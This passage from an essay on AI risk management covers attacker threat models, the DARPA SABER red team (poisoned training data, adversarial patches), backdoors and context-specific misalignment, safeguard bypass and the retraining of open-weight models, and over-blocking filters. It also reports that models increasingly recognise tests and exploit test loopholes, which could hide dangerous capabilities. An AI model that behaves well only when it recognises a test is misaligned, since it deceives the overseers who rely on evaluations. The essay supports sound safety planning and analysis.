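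In every row, the company has a large say in how strong an attacker to assume and whether it has passed. At a nuclear plant, by contrast, the regulator describes the attacker to assume and runs the mock attack.

### An attacker who wants the system to fail

Most of these plans address misuse, where an attacker wants the model to work well so it can help with a weapon or a cyberattack. A dedicated adversary wants the model to fail, so an operator can be well protected against misuse and still be exposed to sabotage.

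Military planners start from that second possibility. DARPA, the US military's research agency, created the SABER programme to build a red team for AI-enabled battlefield systems, such as autonomous ground vehicles and drones. The team is meant to combine hacking and electronic warfare with attacks on the AI itself, such as poisoned training data or physical patches that fool image recognition. Researchers had shown many such attacks on AI in laboratories, but the military knew little about how well they would work in the field.

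An army can assume that a capable enemy will try to make its vehicles fail in wartime, but the operator of a delivery fleet cannot assume it has such an enemy. SABER is therefore a good model for testing a system against a dedicated adversary, but it is not evidence that civilian systems have one.

Some company documents do cover planned failures. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models pose little risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which would include some backdoors. It makes a similar argument about severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, a kind of failure regime. But it lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

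### What experts conclude from a clean test

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, warns that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

By the rule of three, 300 clean tests rule out a failure rate above 1%. But suppose a model would fail in 1% of situations in real use but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which it does 95% of the time. It then fails only 1 test in 2,000, so the developer needs about 6,000 clean tests to rule out a failure rate above 1% in real use. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean tests can rule this out.

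In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that too many of AI researchers' safety cases treat a model as safe because its developer found no problems before release. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. They want AI developers' safety cases to also cover decisions about training and design. This is good advice, but it is harder to follow for a language model than for an engine, because engineers understand much better why an engine works.

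A red team can also fail because nobody asked it to test for the right kinds of misuse. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), methods for anticipating misuse "remain immature", and most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

Even a good list is hard to turn into probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that classical risk assessment assumes engineers can specify most failures in advance. That is realistic for a reactor but not for a general-purpose AI system. Methods from computer security assume human attackers whose abilities are fairly stable. The EU's code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but experts do not agree on what that is.

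Jackson and colleagues also note that simple models often treat the steps of an attack as independent. Suppose an attack has four steps and the average attacker has a 10% chance of managing each one. Multiplying the four chances gives 1 in 10,000. But suppose 1% of attackers are experts, who manage each step 80% of the time, while everyone else manages each step about 9.3% of the time. The average for each step is still 10%, but a randomly chosen attacker now has about a 1 in 240 chance of completing all four, some forty times the first estimate. Experts account for 98% of the successes.

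Bayesian networks, which represent how the chance of each event depends on others, can avoid this mistake and incorporate new evidence from red teams and incidents. But somebody still has to estimate the proportion of experts, and experience with amateurs reveals very little about it.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It states that companies are distributing models with dangerous biological and chemical capabilities behind safeguards that people can consistently bypass. Because prevention alone is not enough, it makes societal resilience a main area of research, including faster repair of software flaws and better responses to incidents.

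The need is greatest for models whose weights anyone can download, where Kerckhoffs's assumption that the enemy has the whole system is literally true. The Singapore Consensus puts these models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models on common benchmarks. So an attacker who cannot break a closed model's safeguards may be able to wait a year or less, download a similar model and remove its safeguards. The Consensus recommends testing downloadable models before release by deliberately retraining them to be harmful.

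There is no agreed way yet to compare AI companies' safeguards. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposes that companies report results on shared benchmarks, how easily people can bypass their safeguards, and how often the safeguards block harmless requests. Companies would report separately on each way they offer a model, because its safeguards may differ between platforms. GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels" to indicate whether the protections are adequate against different kinds of attacker. This would bring AI closer to the nuclear approach, but somebody would still have to decide which level a given model needs.

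### The case against planning for the strongest attacker

The most obvious objection is cost. Few companies could defend themselves against an operation with a billion dollars and a thousand specialists, and a developer that tried might fall behind less careful competitors. Anthropic's collective action argument has some merit, though it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling its models.

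Strong safeguards can also block useful work. If one biology question in a million is malicious, a filter that stops 99% of malicious questions and 0.1% of legitimate ones blocks about 1,000 legitimate questions for every malicious one. A stricter filter that stops 99.9% of malicious questions and 1% of legitimate ones blocks about 10,000. These figures are invented, but when attacks are rare, most of the people a filter blocks will be innocent. GovAI recommends giving vetted researchers access with fewer restrictions and closer oversight. The vetting then has to detect impostors, and the hackers who robbed Binance were good at impersonation.

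A third objection is that planners can always imagine a worse attacker. Jackson and colleagues write that most research on catastrophic AI risks is still qualitative, with few ways to compare the likelihood of different scenarios. Without some limit, planners could spend the whole budget on the most frightening scenario, even if a more ordinary threat, such as an employee opening a malicious file, is much more likely. The game-theoretic case for spreading a defence has the same weakness.

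### The case against planning for a weak one

A risk plan that assumes a weak attacker can go out of date when attacks become cheaper. HAWK, a digital signature scheme, was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

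By RAND's measures, that is ten times a grade 2 attacker's budget but only a tenth of a grade 3 attacker's. In 2024, a planner might well have thought that only a state could find a flaw that two years of public review would miss. The experts' failure to find the flaw was good evidence of what experts could do with the tools they had, but much weaker evidence of what people with better tools could do.

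HAWK is a single case, and it suited an AI search for flaws because a cryptographic scheme has a precise public description and a proposed attack on it is fairly easy to check. Candidates that resisted similar attempts would have attracted less attention. The $100,000 also leaves out the cost of developing the model and the researcher's time and skill. Halving a key's strength need not make forgery practical. Each bit of strength doubles the attacker's work, so a 256-bit key that loses half its bits is still far too strong for anyone to break. The people who found the flaw reported it before anyone had deployed HAWK, so the cheaper search helped the defenders.

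The risk extends beyond AI systems to ordinary software. The Singapore Consensus reports that new AI capabilities abruptly raised the number of real-world flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Developers can fix the flaws they find, but attackers with similar models can find them too.

The faster the cost of an attack falls, the sooner a plan goes out of date. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million to break, well beyond the budget of a grade 3 attacker. If the cost halves every year, a crime syndicate with $1 million can afford the attack after about two years and four months. If it falls tenfold every year, the syndicate can afford it after about eight months. A plan that describes the attacker by money and staff can therefore still describe the syndicate accurately after the safeguard has stopped protecting against it.

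Planners can partly solve this by keeping the same description of the attacker but regularly retesting what such an attacker can do. Every few months, a company could give its red team a grade 3 budget and the best available AI tools, and treat a successful attack as a sign that the safeguard no longer meets the plan. This would cost far less than preparing for a billion-dollar operation. Retesting would not help with models whose weights are already public, because the developer cannot strengthen copies that people have downloaded.
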